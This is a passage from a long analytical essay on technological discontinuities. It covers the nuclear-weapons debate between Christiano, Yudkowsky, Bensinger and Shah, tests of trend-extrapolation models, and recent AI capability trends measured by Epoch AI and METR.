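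The Eiffel Tower of 1889 shows how much a small change in the metric can matter. It was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest ones still standing. Several tall church spires had been lost over the centuries, so the record for surviving structures was lower. Builders then raised it from 147.3 metres in 1874 to 169.3 in 1884, or 2.2 metres a year:

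size of the jump = (300 − 169.3) ÷ 2.2 − 5 = 54 years

The assumed shape of the curve is just as important. For the George Washington Bridge, AI Impacts used a straight line through earlier records, which had risen from 577 feet in 1826 to 1,850 in 1929. An exponential through the same two points gives a much smaller jump:

doubling time = 103 years ÷ log₂(1,850 ÷ 577) = 61 years

size of the jump = 61 × log₂(3,500 ÷ 1,850) − 2 = about 54 years

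The same change reduces the Paris Gun's jump to about 61 years, YBCO's to about 34 and the second telegraph's to about 12. The R-7 missile's jump also falls below a hundred years with an exponential trend, so half of the ten large jumps exceed a century only if the earlier trend is a straight line. AI Impacts generally uses a straight line when the earlier records do not curve upwards, which is reasonable, but a few scattered records often fit either shape. The atomic bomb, the pyramid, the *Great Eastern* and the first telegraph are well over a century ahead of either trend.

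Sempere had the same problem with travel time around the world. The change to liners and trains in 1870 was a jump of 740 years if he counted the days saved, and 1,986 years if he treated every halving of the time as equal progress.

### A sample of fifty technologies

Sempere later tried to estimate how common jumps are among technologies that had not been selected for having them. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had probably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had included a sudden jump. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not.

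He classed 12 of the 50, or 24 per cent, as big discontinuities, including nuclear weapons, aviation, printing, radar, aluminium production and the transistor. He assumed that about a third of these would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large robust discontinuity, which left 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. For technologies that do jump, he estimated the chance of a big jump at about 1 per cent a year, because the first one came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later.

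A researcher on the AI Impacts survey replied that Sempere had used the wrong fraction. The 32 per cent figure describes trends that had already passed an initial check, but Sempere needed the share of apparently big jumps that hold up under close study. The survey had covered eight of his technologies, seven of which he had rated as plausibly big, and had found large robust jumps in three. Applying a fraction of three in seven would leave about 5 of the 50, or 10 per cent. Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to tell the two fractions apart.

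His sample is fairer than the survey's, but his judgements are less careful. He did not need numerical records, so he could include technologies that are hard to measure. But he acknowledged that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many of them. His categories also range from robotics to condoms, and a broader field has more chances to contain a jump. He did not find this effect for big discontinuities, which made up 24 per cent of both broad and narrow categories.

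Another reader doubted that the distinction was useful at all, because a historian with enough hindsight and enough variables can make almost any development look continuous, even one that shocked the people it affected. The reader asked whether progress in large ships would have seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not searched for smooth curves. He counted radar as a big discontinuity even though it improved gradually over several versions during the Second World War, because huge state funding made progress so fast that German submarines became much less effective.

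## 2018–2022: the dispute over what the bomb shows

Much of the recent interest in technological jumps comes from people trying to forecast artificial intelligence (AI). Some expect AI's effects to grow for years before it surpasses people at most kinds of work. Others expect one system to leap far ahead of everything before it, with little warning. Between 2018 and 2022 the two groups argued repeatedly about nuclear weapons, which are the hardest case for anyone who expects technology to improve gradually.

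### Competition and easy gains

Paul Christiano set out the gradual view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, later answered it section by section. The two then argued directly and published the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than the best one and does nearly as much. If the best version would be worth a fortune, somebody should already have built the slightly worse one. The more people are trying to improve something, the more likely they are to have found the easy improvements, leaving only those that take a lot of work. He therefore expected jumps to be common in individual projects and neglected fields, but rare at the leading edge of a crowded field.

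Suppose a hundred workshops compete to sell the best water pump. A simple new valve that doubled the output would make its inventor rich, so one of them has probably already tried it. If only two hobbyists make pumps, the same valve might go undiscovered for decades.

The debate continued in September 2021 with more participants, in a transcript by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. Christiano applied the argument to the Wright brothers. He said few people were working on aeroplanes because the first ones would be worth little, and flying became important only after an industry had greatly improved them. He gave a similar explanation for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Individual programmers had set the earlier records, whereas DeepMind was a large laboratory. This is a social explanation, because it attributes the size of the jump to a sudden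 increase in effort. Christiano thought that even this jump was worth only a few years of progress.

Christiano drew testable predictions from the argument. He said that if a world-ending system could come out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should too. He expected Codex, a program that writes computer code, to earn under $10 million a year at first and then roughly double its revenue annually. He also expected rivals to erode the lead of the chipmaker Nvidia, and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world. That prediction was about how long a lead lasts, not how large a jump is, but its failure suggests that competition can erode a lead more slowly than he assumed.

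The argument fits the history of chemical explosives well. Armies wanted better explosives and many chemists worked on them, but by Korzekwa's estimate they improved by only about 20 per cent in a century. The bomb, however, came from physicists who had not been trying to make explosives. Nobody had made the easy gains from fission before 1939, because nobody knew about fission. Explosives were therefore a crowded field that still produced an enormous jump. If the field is defined as nuclear explosives instead, it was empty, and the argument yields no prediction. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, raised a related objection in the September discussion, that undiscovered physical facts can produce surprises even in a perfectly efficient market.

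### Christiano's exception for the bomb

Christiano agreed that nuclear weapons were a discontinuity. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* he called the arguments for a jump much stronger here than for any other technology. There are only a few kinds of potential energy, each with its own typical density, and the gap between chemical and nuclear energy is huge. Energy density matters a great deal in war. Designers also cannot make a nuclear weapon much cheaper by making it weaker or less reliable, because it depends on a chain reaction. He concluded that the gradual view implies no strong prediction about the bomb.

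These conditions fit his general argument, which depends on someone having a reason to build a worse version first. A crude aeroplane is cheaper than a good one and can still carry a passenger a short way, but a crude atomic bomb needs nearly as much uranium as a good one.

But anyone can protect a theory by finding a special reason for each failure, so a fairer test is whether a forecaster could have recognised the exception before the bomb existed. Rutherford and Soddy had measured the energy gap by 1903, and every air force knew that the weight of a bomb mattered. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum explained in 1940 why a small lump of uranium would not explode. Its readers could therefore have applied all of Christiano's conditions five years before Hiroshima. Nobody could have done so in 1935, because the condition about weak bombs depends on facts about fission, which was discovered in 1938.

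*uncontrollable super powerful explosives* is a story told as a dialogue, in which a Gradualist and a Catastrophist argue about a possible new explosive. A comment on the story explains that readers should apply the same kind of test, by forgetting that nuclear weapons are real and judging the arguments by what the two characters could have known.

Christiano's conditions may be sufficient for a jump, but they are not necessary, since several other large jumps do not meet them. The George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun did not use a new kind of energy, and engineers could have built a somewhat shorter bridge or a somewhat weaker gun for less money. The first non-stop Atlantic flight does meet the condition about weak versions, because an aeroplane that could fly only halfway across was no use for the crossing.

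### The pile in Chicago

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a cause can change gradually while its effect changes abruptly. His example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. He wrote that a pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction certainly existed before one that could, but only an hour before.

What matters in a pile is the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in each round of the reaction for every neutron in the round before. Yudkowsky compared factors of 0.999 and 1.001. Starting from a million neutrons, the difference after 10,000 rounds is:

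at 0.999: 1,000,000 × 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = about 45 neutrons

at 1.001: 1,000,000 × 1.001¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = about 22 billion neutrons

A 0.2 per cent difference in the neutron multiplication factor changes the result nearly 500-million-fold. Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI might cross a similar threshold, and that Christiano was wrong to assume that mediocre self-improvement would come years before great self-improvement.

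The mathematics is correct, but on its first run the pile produced only about half a watt, less than a torch bulb uses. A small share of the neutrons from fission come out seconds late, which slowed the growth enough for people to control it. Fermi had also seen the threshold coming. In 1941 his team's first large test pile gave a multiplication factor of about 0.87, and the figure rose as they obtained purer materials and improved the design. Anyone tracking that factor would have had more than a year's warning, which the piles' energy output alone would not have given.

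Grace had Yudkowsky's analogy in mind in 2015 when she distinguished the sudden change in a nuclear pile from the jump in the record for explosives. The threshold affects that record only indirectly, by making a weak bomb nearly as expensive as a strong one.

Yudkowsky also used nuclear weapons as an example. He argued that an earlier device with 95 per cent of a technology need not have even 10 per cent of its effect. He said there was no currency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, "let alone a preatomic bomb". The Wright brothers' earlier machines were kites and gliders, not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower.

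These examples show that effects don't always grow in step with technology. But Christiano claimed that they usually do, and only a count across many technologies could refute that.

### Does physics care about impact?

Bensinger asked what could possibly make first versions of technologies weak in general. He argued that physics "doesn't care" what people find important, so a first aircraft, bomb or AI system will have whatever effect its workings imply. By this reasoning, people should not estimate the power of the first nuclear weapon from the fact that the first steam engine and telescope did not transform the world.

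He extended the argument to the effort behind the bomb, which required rare materials, many scientists and a large industrial project because of physical facts. He thought that if physics had allowed one person to build a bomb quietly, somebody would have done it, much as the mathematician Andrew Wiles worked in secret for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem.

He is right that physics set a minimum cost, because uranium-235 is so hard to separate. But this explains only part of the timing, since the governments that never built the factories during the war faced the same minimum.

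Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that a pattern can be evidence before anyone can explain it. If new discoveries in field after field very rarely have a large effect at once, Shah thought it reasonable to infer that some unknown cause produces the pattern and will probably go on doing so. The alternative is to treat the fields as unrelated, in which case the pattern is no guide to the next one. Bensinger accepted the logic of Shah's inference but doubted that it was strong enough to make a sudden leap in AI absurd.

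If Bensinger is right, the effects of new technologies should vary with the physics of each case, and a forecaster who knows that physics should gain little from a list of other inventions. If Shah is right, first versions should be weak even in fields where nobody can see why they must be. Christiano suggested that competition and the difficulty of useful work could cause this, since both are common to many fields with different physics.

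### An observer in 1800

Bensinger tested the idea with a thought experiment. An alien tells someone in 1800 that totally new physics will one day let people build a bomb powerful enough to destroy a city. The person must then estimate how likely it is that the first such bomb will destroy the Earth, perhaps by setting fire to the atmosphere. Bensinger thought the past sizes of boats and buildings would be almost no help in making that estimate.

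Shah began with a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as comparable. He supposed that nuclear weapons were the only technology out of 20 to have had an immediate, enormous effect:

1 ÷ 20 = 5 per cent

He thought the observer should start from about that figure. However, someone in 1800 could not have counted nuclear weapons, which leaves no such case among 19. No cases in 19 does not mean no chance. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of cases and two to the total:

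(0 + 1) ÷ (19 + 2) = 4.8 per cent

So removing the hindsight barely changes Shah's starting figure.

The alien's mention of new physics changes it much more. Shah agreed that this detail should move the observer away from 5 per cent, but did not say how far. The answer depends on how many of the 20 technologies also relied on new physics. The numbers below are invented, and assume that nuclear weapons are always among them:

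| Technologies that relied on new physics | Chance, counting nuclear weapons | Chance in 1800, by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

As the comparison becomes more relevant, it rests on fewer cases. In the bottom row, an observer in 1800 has no cases at all, so the 50 per cent reflects complete ignorance. Shah agreed that reference classes become harder to use at that point, but he would not have discarded them, because unknown patterns might apply even to new physics. Bensinger thought that only the physics could justify much confidence either way.

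The 1946 calculation about nitrogen in the atmosphere eventually answered the question, which no count of past inventions could have done. The Earth's survival does not show whose starting estimate was better, however, because a disaster is unlikely at a probability of either 5 or 33 per cent.

The thought experiment also takes for granted the enormous historical jump from TNT to the first atomic bomb. The alien has already announced a bomb that can destroy a city, so the only question is how far the first one will exceed that. The gradual view does rather well on that question, since the Hiroshima bomb destroyed most of one medium-sized city, and Castle Bravo, a thousand times as powerful, came nine years later.

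### What the Sun could have revealed

Bensinger suggested a version in which the alien says that the bomb will use processes like those in the Sun. Shah answered that this would help only if the observer knew that the Sun was not an ordinary fire. People could have learned that from measurements well before anyone discovered radioactivity. The calculation below uses modern values for the Sun's mass and output, and 24 megajoules per kilogram for coal from Grace's list of energy sources:

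energy in a Sun made of coal = 2 × 10³⁰ kg × 24,000,000 joules per kg = 4.8 × 10³⁷ joules

time to burn it = 4.8 × 10³⁷ ÷ 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules per second = about 1.3 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 4,000 years

A Sun made of coal would have burned out within recorded history. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that ordinary burning was not enough, and many concluded that the Sun drew its energy from slow contraction under gravity. A reader of the transcript recalls that this gave the Sun a maximum age below the minimum geologists would accept, and that the geologists were right. The mismatch was a sign of an unknown source of energy, but it did not show when a bomb might be built or whether anyone on Earth could use the source.

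### Choosing the reference class

Shah used a hypothetical American, Alice, to defend starting from general frequencies. Knowing nothing else about her, you would put the chance that she has a fake skeleton hidden in her home below 10 per cent, then raise it sharply on learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Bensinger compared using general frequencies to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it may not have your book because most shops don't sell books.

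In both examples, specific knowledge should replace general frequencies as it becomes available. Bensinger and Shah disagreed mainly about how much specific knowledge they had. By the end, Shah accepted Bensinger's reasoning about the observer in 1800. He thought the important remaining question was whether AI with general, human-like abilities would involve anything comparable to totally new physics, and he guessed that it would not. More facts about the bomb would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about AI.

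Richard Ngo, who took part in the same discussion, thought history might still help by showing how rarely people make great leaps of insight, or how often they overestimate a new invention. Bensinger replied that neither fact would help anyone estimate the power of a nuclear explosion. He was right about power, but a record of how often people make great discoveries does bear on timing. In 1935, it would have been a reason not to expect fission in any particular year.

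Sempere and Shah also disagreed about how often big jumps happen. Sempere commented that his sample of 50 technologies had a much higher rate of big jumps than 5 per cent. Shah answered that the sample's 24 per cent was the chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history, whereas he was estimating the chance of a very large one at a particular moment. He added that people could probably have foreseen many jumps that came from physics, including nuclear weapons, though he admitted this might be hindsight.

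Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, objected to Bensinger that if a sudden leap deserves more than a 5 per cent chance because it depends on unknown physical facts, so do the promises of countless new companies. The investor Peter Thiel, for example, had backed many companies with bold plans for physical technologies, and Karnofsky did not think any had come close to achieving them.

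The bomb's supporters in 1940 had better evidence than most such companies, because physicists had already measured the energy of fission and detected the neutrons it releases. Before 1938, atomic energy was more like the promises Karnofsky had in mind, because the energy existed but nobody knew how to release it.

A commenter on the transcript, davidad, described the disagreement mathematically. Many changing quantities are a mixture of steady drift, small random movements and occasional jumps. He suggested that people who expect gradual progress treat the jumps as negligible, while their opponents neglect the small movements. Past data are useful for predicting the small movements, because these are similar across fields, but are of little help with rare, large jumps, which differ from case to case.

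A forecaster could have learned little from the record for explosives about the chance or size of a jump like the one in 1945. By AI Impacts' dates, 1,142 years passed between gunpowder and hexanitrobenzene without a jump remotely like it. If such jumps came at random once every 380 years on average, the chance of so long a gap would be about 5 per cent. A forecaster could therefore have concluded that they were probably rarer than that, which still allows a chance of up to about 12 per cent in any 50 years. The record also contained no large jump from which to estimate the size of a future one.

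### Are first versions always bad?

In 2022, Korzekwa looked for patterns in how major inventions arrive, but he had not tested them rigorously. He claimed that first versions are usually almost useless. A simple explanation is that making something work at all is easier if you ignore most practical requirements. For example, Alcock and Brown's aeroplane crossed the Atlantic because its builders had adapted a bomber for range and given up its ability to carry bombs.

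He thought the bomb's makers would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon, if not for the haste, secrecy and scarcity that made the bomb an exception.

One reader strongly disagreed, arguing that getting enough uranium or plutonium was the hardest part and that the critical mass ruled out a useful low-energy test. Designers later had to work hard to make nuclear explosions as small as those of the largest conventional bombs. Korzekwa replied that the less useful device he had in mind would have been larger and heavier, like the gun-type plutonium bomb that engineers abandoned partly because it would have been too long for an aircraft. He had not meant a device with a much weaker explosion.

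The hydrogen bomb supports this reply. The bulky first device of 1952 weighed about 74 tonnes with its cooling equipment, yet it exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT:

10,000,000 ÷ 74 = about 135,000 times its own weight of TNT

That is 30 times the figure for Fat Man. The designers tested an impractical device first when circumstances allowed it, as Korzekwa would expect, but the device was still powerful for its weight.

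The same reader gave the Hiroshima bomb as a good example of a crude first version that was still overwhelmingly powerful. The bomb, a simple gun-type device, split less than one kilogram of its roughly 64 kilograms of uranium. It was poor by later standards but far better than any earlier bomb. Bensinger had drawn the same distinction in 2021. He agreed that the first generally intelligent AI would be bad compared with its successors, but saw no reason why it should be unimpressive compared with its predecessors.

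Korzekwa also observed that rapid progress often comes shortly before a major advance. Even the atomic bomb came a few years after a notable improvement in chemical explosives. If this pattern is reliable, it could provide a warning, but the better chemical explosive played no part in the discovery of fission. Korzekwa suggested that war might have caused both the improvement and the bomb. The improvement was at most a sign that governments were spending more on explosives, and no one could have predicted from it what that spending would produce.

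### The laser

The laser was Korzekwa's main evidence that physics alone doesn't make a first version powerful. Its light is intense and coherent, meaning that the waves are regular, and he considered this physical advantage at least as large as the bomb's. The first useful laser was also about as simple as the Hiroshima bomb. But the very first laser, which Theodore Maiman built in 1960, had little practical use. According to Korzekwa, Maiman finished first partly because his rivals were attempting designs that had clearer uses but were much harder to get right.

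If Korzekwa is right that the difference came from the cost of trying again, first versions should be better when experiments are more expensive, even if the physical advantage is the same. An expensive technology whose first version was weak and useless would count against his explanation.

Comparing the bomb with the laser does not separate society from physics very cleanly, because the cost of a failed experiment depends partly on physics. A small, weak laser can be built cheaply, but even a small atomic explosion needs a critical mass of scarce material. Demand also differed, since armies already had uses for a bigger explosion, while most of the laser's uses had yet to be invented. The laser shows that a large physical advantage does not guarantee an immediate effect, but we cannot tell from it how much of the bomb's immediate effect came from haste and secrecy.

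### Can some measure always be found that looks smooth?

The reader who attributed the bomb's importance to the laws of nature also attacked the whole method of looking for trends. The reader argued that anyone can choose a technology, a period and a metric to suit a story, and that people had done so with the bomb by choosing explosive energy per dollar, on which AI Impacts found no clear jump. In the reader's view, a claim that some metric always improves smoothly explains nothing, because it can never be proved wrong. The reader added that nobody studying conventional explosives would have thought to plot energy density before knowing about nuclear weapons.

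Yudkowsky had predicted the same habit the year before. He wrote that however suddenly AI arrived, somebody would look back and find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it.

Metrics can exaggerate jumps just as easily. The reader's counterexample was the first Atlantic telegraph, which supposedly cut communication delay more than ten-million-fold at once. That could be true only of a single electrical pulse. For a 140-character message, the improvement in AI Impacts' data was 32-fold, about 300,000 times smaller.

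A participant in the discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* proposed measuring bombs by the time needed to destroy a target, because dollars and tons of TNT don't show the military difference between destroying it in one mission and in a whole campaign. This metric also gives mixed results. In March 1945 about 280 American bombers burned nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo in one night, while the Hiroshima bomb destroyed about 4.7 square miles. A fleet could already ruin a large part of a city in hours, so the time per target barely changed, but the area destroyed per bomber rose about 80-fold.

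The remedy is to choose the metric before the result is known. Christiano partly did this by limiting his claim to quantities that people care about or already track. During the war, air forces tracked the tons of bombs they dropped. By that metric, an aircraft that could carry about ten tons of conventional bombs delivered the equivalent of 15,000 tons over Hiroshima. Progress was therefore not smooth, and Christiano was right that he needed an exception.

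Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, not proposing a law. He said that nuclear weapons belonged in the comparison even though they were an exception, and that their history should make people more worried about AI. The reader agreed with him about the facts, but still did not see what anyone could learn from the first laser. The reader pointed out that the answer depends on what counts as first, as with the steam engine, which could date from antiquity or the eighteenth century. Nuclear technology is similarly ambiguous, since it began with overwhelming power if the bomb counts as its first version, but with half a watt if Fermi's pile does.

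The reader advised forecasters to study physical limits and measurements, such as atomic masses, and to draw no lessons from history. Atomic masses are a sound guide to the size of the bomb's jump, but they also show a large store of energy in lead, which nobody has managed to use. A forecaster has to look at what happened to earlier physical possibilities to judge how often they become working technologies.

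## 2013–2026: how well trend extrapolation has done

Researchers test trend extrapolation with hindcasts, in which they make a forecast using only the data up to some past year and compare it with what happened next. Since 2013 they have made thousands of these forecasts, mostly for the cost of ordinary products such as plastics, computer memory, beer and solar panels.

### Time or effort

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the yearly cost and production of 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each, and tested six formulas against them. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles.

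The two laws suggest different causes. If Moore's law is right, progress comes with time, whatever anyone spends. If Wright's law is right, it comes with experience, and a government could bring it forward by ordering more. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but only by a small margin, because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose that each doubling of total production cuts cost by 20 per cent, and that production doubles every three years:

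cost after one year = 0.8^(1/3) = 0.93 of the old cost

Cost then falls by about 7 per cent a year under either law. Researchers can tell the laws apart only when production suddenly speeds up or slows down, and Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also reports that the two laws performed almost equally well. When one gave a bad forecast, the other usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. A smooth trend over time is therefore poor evidence that technology improves by itself, since steadily growing effort would produce the same curve.

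A more complicated formula combining time and production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Forecasts from the simple formulas also soon became imprecise. Using Moore's law, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected typical error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

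### A steady trend with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Their model has two parts, a steady trend and a random shock each year:

log cost next year = log cost this year + trend + shock

The logarithm turns percentage changes into sums. Later years do not undo a shock. If a shortage makes solar panels 15 per cent dearer this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price, so errors accumulate. For a forecast *h* years ahead, based on the last *m* yearly changes, the expected error is:

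average of (error ÷ K)² = (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (h + h² ÷ m)

Here *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock, estimated from the same data. The term *h* comes from future shocks up to the forecast date, and *h*² ÷ *m* comes from error in measuring the trend, which matters more the further the forecaster extends it. The fraction at the front allows for error in estimating *K*. With five yearly changes, the typical error is about 1.5 times *K* after one year and 14 times *K* after twenty. With 16 changes, the twenty-year error is about half as large.

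Farmer and Lafond tested the formula against 6,391 hindcasts, each using five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and once the researchers allowed for this, the model matched the errors well.

Their forecast for solar panels shows what such a model offers. The price had fallen by about 0.10 a year on the logarithmic scale, with typical shocks of 0.15. Allowing for runs of good and bad years, the forecast from 2013 to 2030 works out as follows:

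expected fall = 17 × 0.10 = 1.7

typical error = about 1.03

chance that the price does not fall = chance of an error above 1.7 ÷ 1.03 = 1.65 typical errors = about 5 per cent

The data included several sudden changes of trend, but Farmer and Lafond concluded that these were "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". They also found little evidence that extreme shocks were more frequent than a bell curve implies.

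That conclusion applies to the kind of technology they studied. They used products with years of comparable price records, so a product was less likely to qualify if something completely different had suddenly replaced it. They also measured cost, and even the atomic bomb shows no clear jump by that measure. The technologies that improved fastest were the least predictable, and DNA sequencing was the most erratic.

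### When trends beat the experts

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar method to energy using Wright's law. Earlier tests on 50 technologies had produced about 6,000 forecasts, and the errors were close to the expected size at every forecast horizon up to 20 years.

They compared this record with 2,905 projections of solar costs from large models of energy and the economy. On average, the projections had costs falling by 2.6 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020, and none reached 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year:

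projected cost after ten years = 0.974¹⁰ = 77 per cent of the 2010 cost

actual cost after ten years = 0.85¹⁰ = 20 per cent

A forecast of solar costs from 2010 that used Wright's law was far more accurate than the modellers' projections. The modellers had often assumed a floor below which solar costs could not fall, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. Way and colleagues knew of no evidence for such floors. The modellers did not intend their projections as forecasts, so the comparison is a little unfair, but governments used them for planning.

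Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. A simple trend would have shown that those costs were rising.

Extrapolation can mislead, especially about where growth will level off. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting curves that rise steeply and then flatten.

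### The same model in 1925

Farmer and Lafond's model can show what a careful forecaster would have predicted for explosives before the atomic bomb. Suppose the forecaster works in 1925, has a century of data and looks 20 years ahead. On commonly published values, the record relative effectiveness factor was 0.55 for gunpowder in 1825. It rose to 1.10 with guncotton in 1845, 1.54 with nitroglycerin in 1846 and 1.66 with PETN in 1894. A random walk describes records imperfectly because records cannot fall, but these data make a jump look more likely because they include the 1840s, when the record nearly tripled in two years.

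The average gain is 0.011 a year on the logarithmic scale, and the typical shock is 0.077:

expected gain by 1945 = 20 × 0.011 = 0.22

typical error = 0.077 × √(20 + 20² ÷ 100) = 0.38

gain needed to reach Fat Man = ln(4,500 ÷ 1.66) = 7.9

distance from the forecast = (7.9 − 0.22) ÷ 0.38 = about 20 typical errors

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives an error that large a chance of about 1 in 10³⁷. If the forecaster treats the size of a typical shock as known exactly, instead of estimated from the data, the chance drops to about 1 in 10⁹². This choice changes the answer by a factor of 10⁵⁵, so neither number is meaningful as a probability. For the bomb to have had even a one-in-a-thousand chance, typical yearly shocks in explosives would have had to be about 50 per cent. Of the 66 technologies in the 2015 study, only DNA sequencing was that erratic.

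Yet the forecast was good for chemical explosives. It predicted a record of about 2.1 in 1945, with a typical range of 1.4 to 3.0, and hexanitrobenzene had reached about 1.8 by then. Even octanitrocubane, which chemists first made in 1999, reaches only about 2.4.

The model fails to predict the bomb because every gain in the data came from rearranging the same few kinds of atom into new molecules. The size of those gains reflects how much chemists' luck and skill varied, and gives no information about the energy inside a nucleus, which no explosive had yet used. More data of the same kind would have made the forecaster more confident without adding any information about that energy. Allowing for rare, extreme shocks would have raised the predicted odds of such a jump, but the forecaster would have had to guess how extreme the shocks could be.

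Grace suggested that forecasters could avoid surprises by finding metrics that do not change abruptly. Cost per ton of TNT may have been such a metric in 1945, but someone who followed it could have been roughly right about the price of explosive energy without foreseeing that a single aircraft would soon be able to destroy a city.

### Why Moore's law stayed smooth

Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. The trend lasted for decades, even as engineers changed the materials, the shape of the transistor and how they printed it. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long curve as many S-shaped curves laid end to end, with each new method taking over as the previous one levelled off. Forecasters who used envelope curves assumed this pattern.

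Physics allowed transistors to improve gradually. Making a transistor 30 per cent narrower and shorter halves its area, and for decades it also made the transistor faster and reduced its power use. Smaller reductions in size brought smaller benefits, with no threshold like a critical mass that engineers had to reach before their work was useful. A company could therefore sell each improvement and use the money to develop the next.

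Physics did not set the pace, however. Chip companies used Moore's law to plan their research, so the forecast helped to produce the result, as MacKenzie argued. They also had to spend more and more to stay on schedule. According to a rule known as Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years:

transistors per chip after 20 years = 2¹⁰ = about 1,000 times as many

cost of a factory after 20 years = 2⁵ = 32 times as much

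Competition added pressure, since a company that fell behind the schedule could expect a rival to keep to it. The effects of planning and competition are hard to separate, but they could keep a trend regular only while physics left room for small improvements. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose rapidly until about 2005 and then almost stopped rising because faster chips became too hot, even though the same companies had the same rivals, planned just as carefully, and went on adding transistors.

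Even this trend is less regular over longer periods. Nagy and colleagues cite research showing that information technology has improved faster than exponentially, so a forecaster who extended an early exponential trend would have underestimated later progress.

### Steps inside the curve

A smooth long-run trend can also hide abrupt steps. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied about 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each capability, such as the speed of a memory chip, they tracked the level that only the best 1 per cent of products reached. They counted a rise of more than about 26 per cent between observations as a substantial advance.

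In 29 capabilities examined closely, 49 of 63 episodes of advance lasted a single year. Among advances followed for three years, the first year supplied 79 per cent of the total gain on average. An average rate of improvement can therefore be a poor guide to any particular year. These advances are not necessarily discontinuities in the sense used here, because if a capability has been improving by 26 per cent a year, such an advance is only one year's progress.

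M'Hamdi and Jeong then used 204 capabilities to try to predict which years would bring an advance. One model used only the past behaviour of the best products. Another added 20 facts about the market, including the number of products and the competition between manufacturers. The extra facts made forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the larger model predicted about a 35 per cent chance of an advance, an advance followed only 10 per cent of the time. The catalogues contained no sales figures or direct measure of what buyers wanted, so demand may still matter in ways these data could not show.

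### Artificial intelligence as a current test

AI offers a test whose outcome is still open, and the answer depends heavily on the metric. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90 per cent faster than before. The pace has been steady since. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026):

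size of the jump at the recent pace = (167 − 150) ÷ 15 − 1.07 = about 0.06 years, or three weeks

A forecaster who had extended the slower pace from GPT-4, which scored 125.8 in March 2023, would have been wrong by more:

size of the jump at the earlier pace = (167 − 125.8) ÷ 7.9 − 3.5 = about 1.7 years

Both figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity. Epoch AI's data show a change of pace, which can matter a great deal even if no single record is a jump.

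METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast for a year later depends on which past records the forecaster uses:

| Records used | Time for the task length to double | Forecast one year after the 320-minute record |
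|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimates a doubling time of a little over four months, using tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time. METR's data cannot yet test the three forecasts, because all three are longer than 16 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks.

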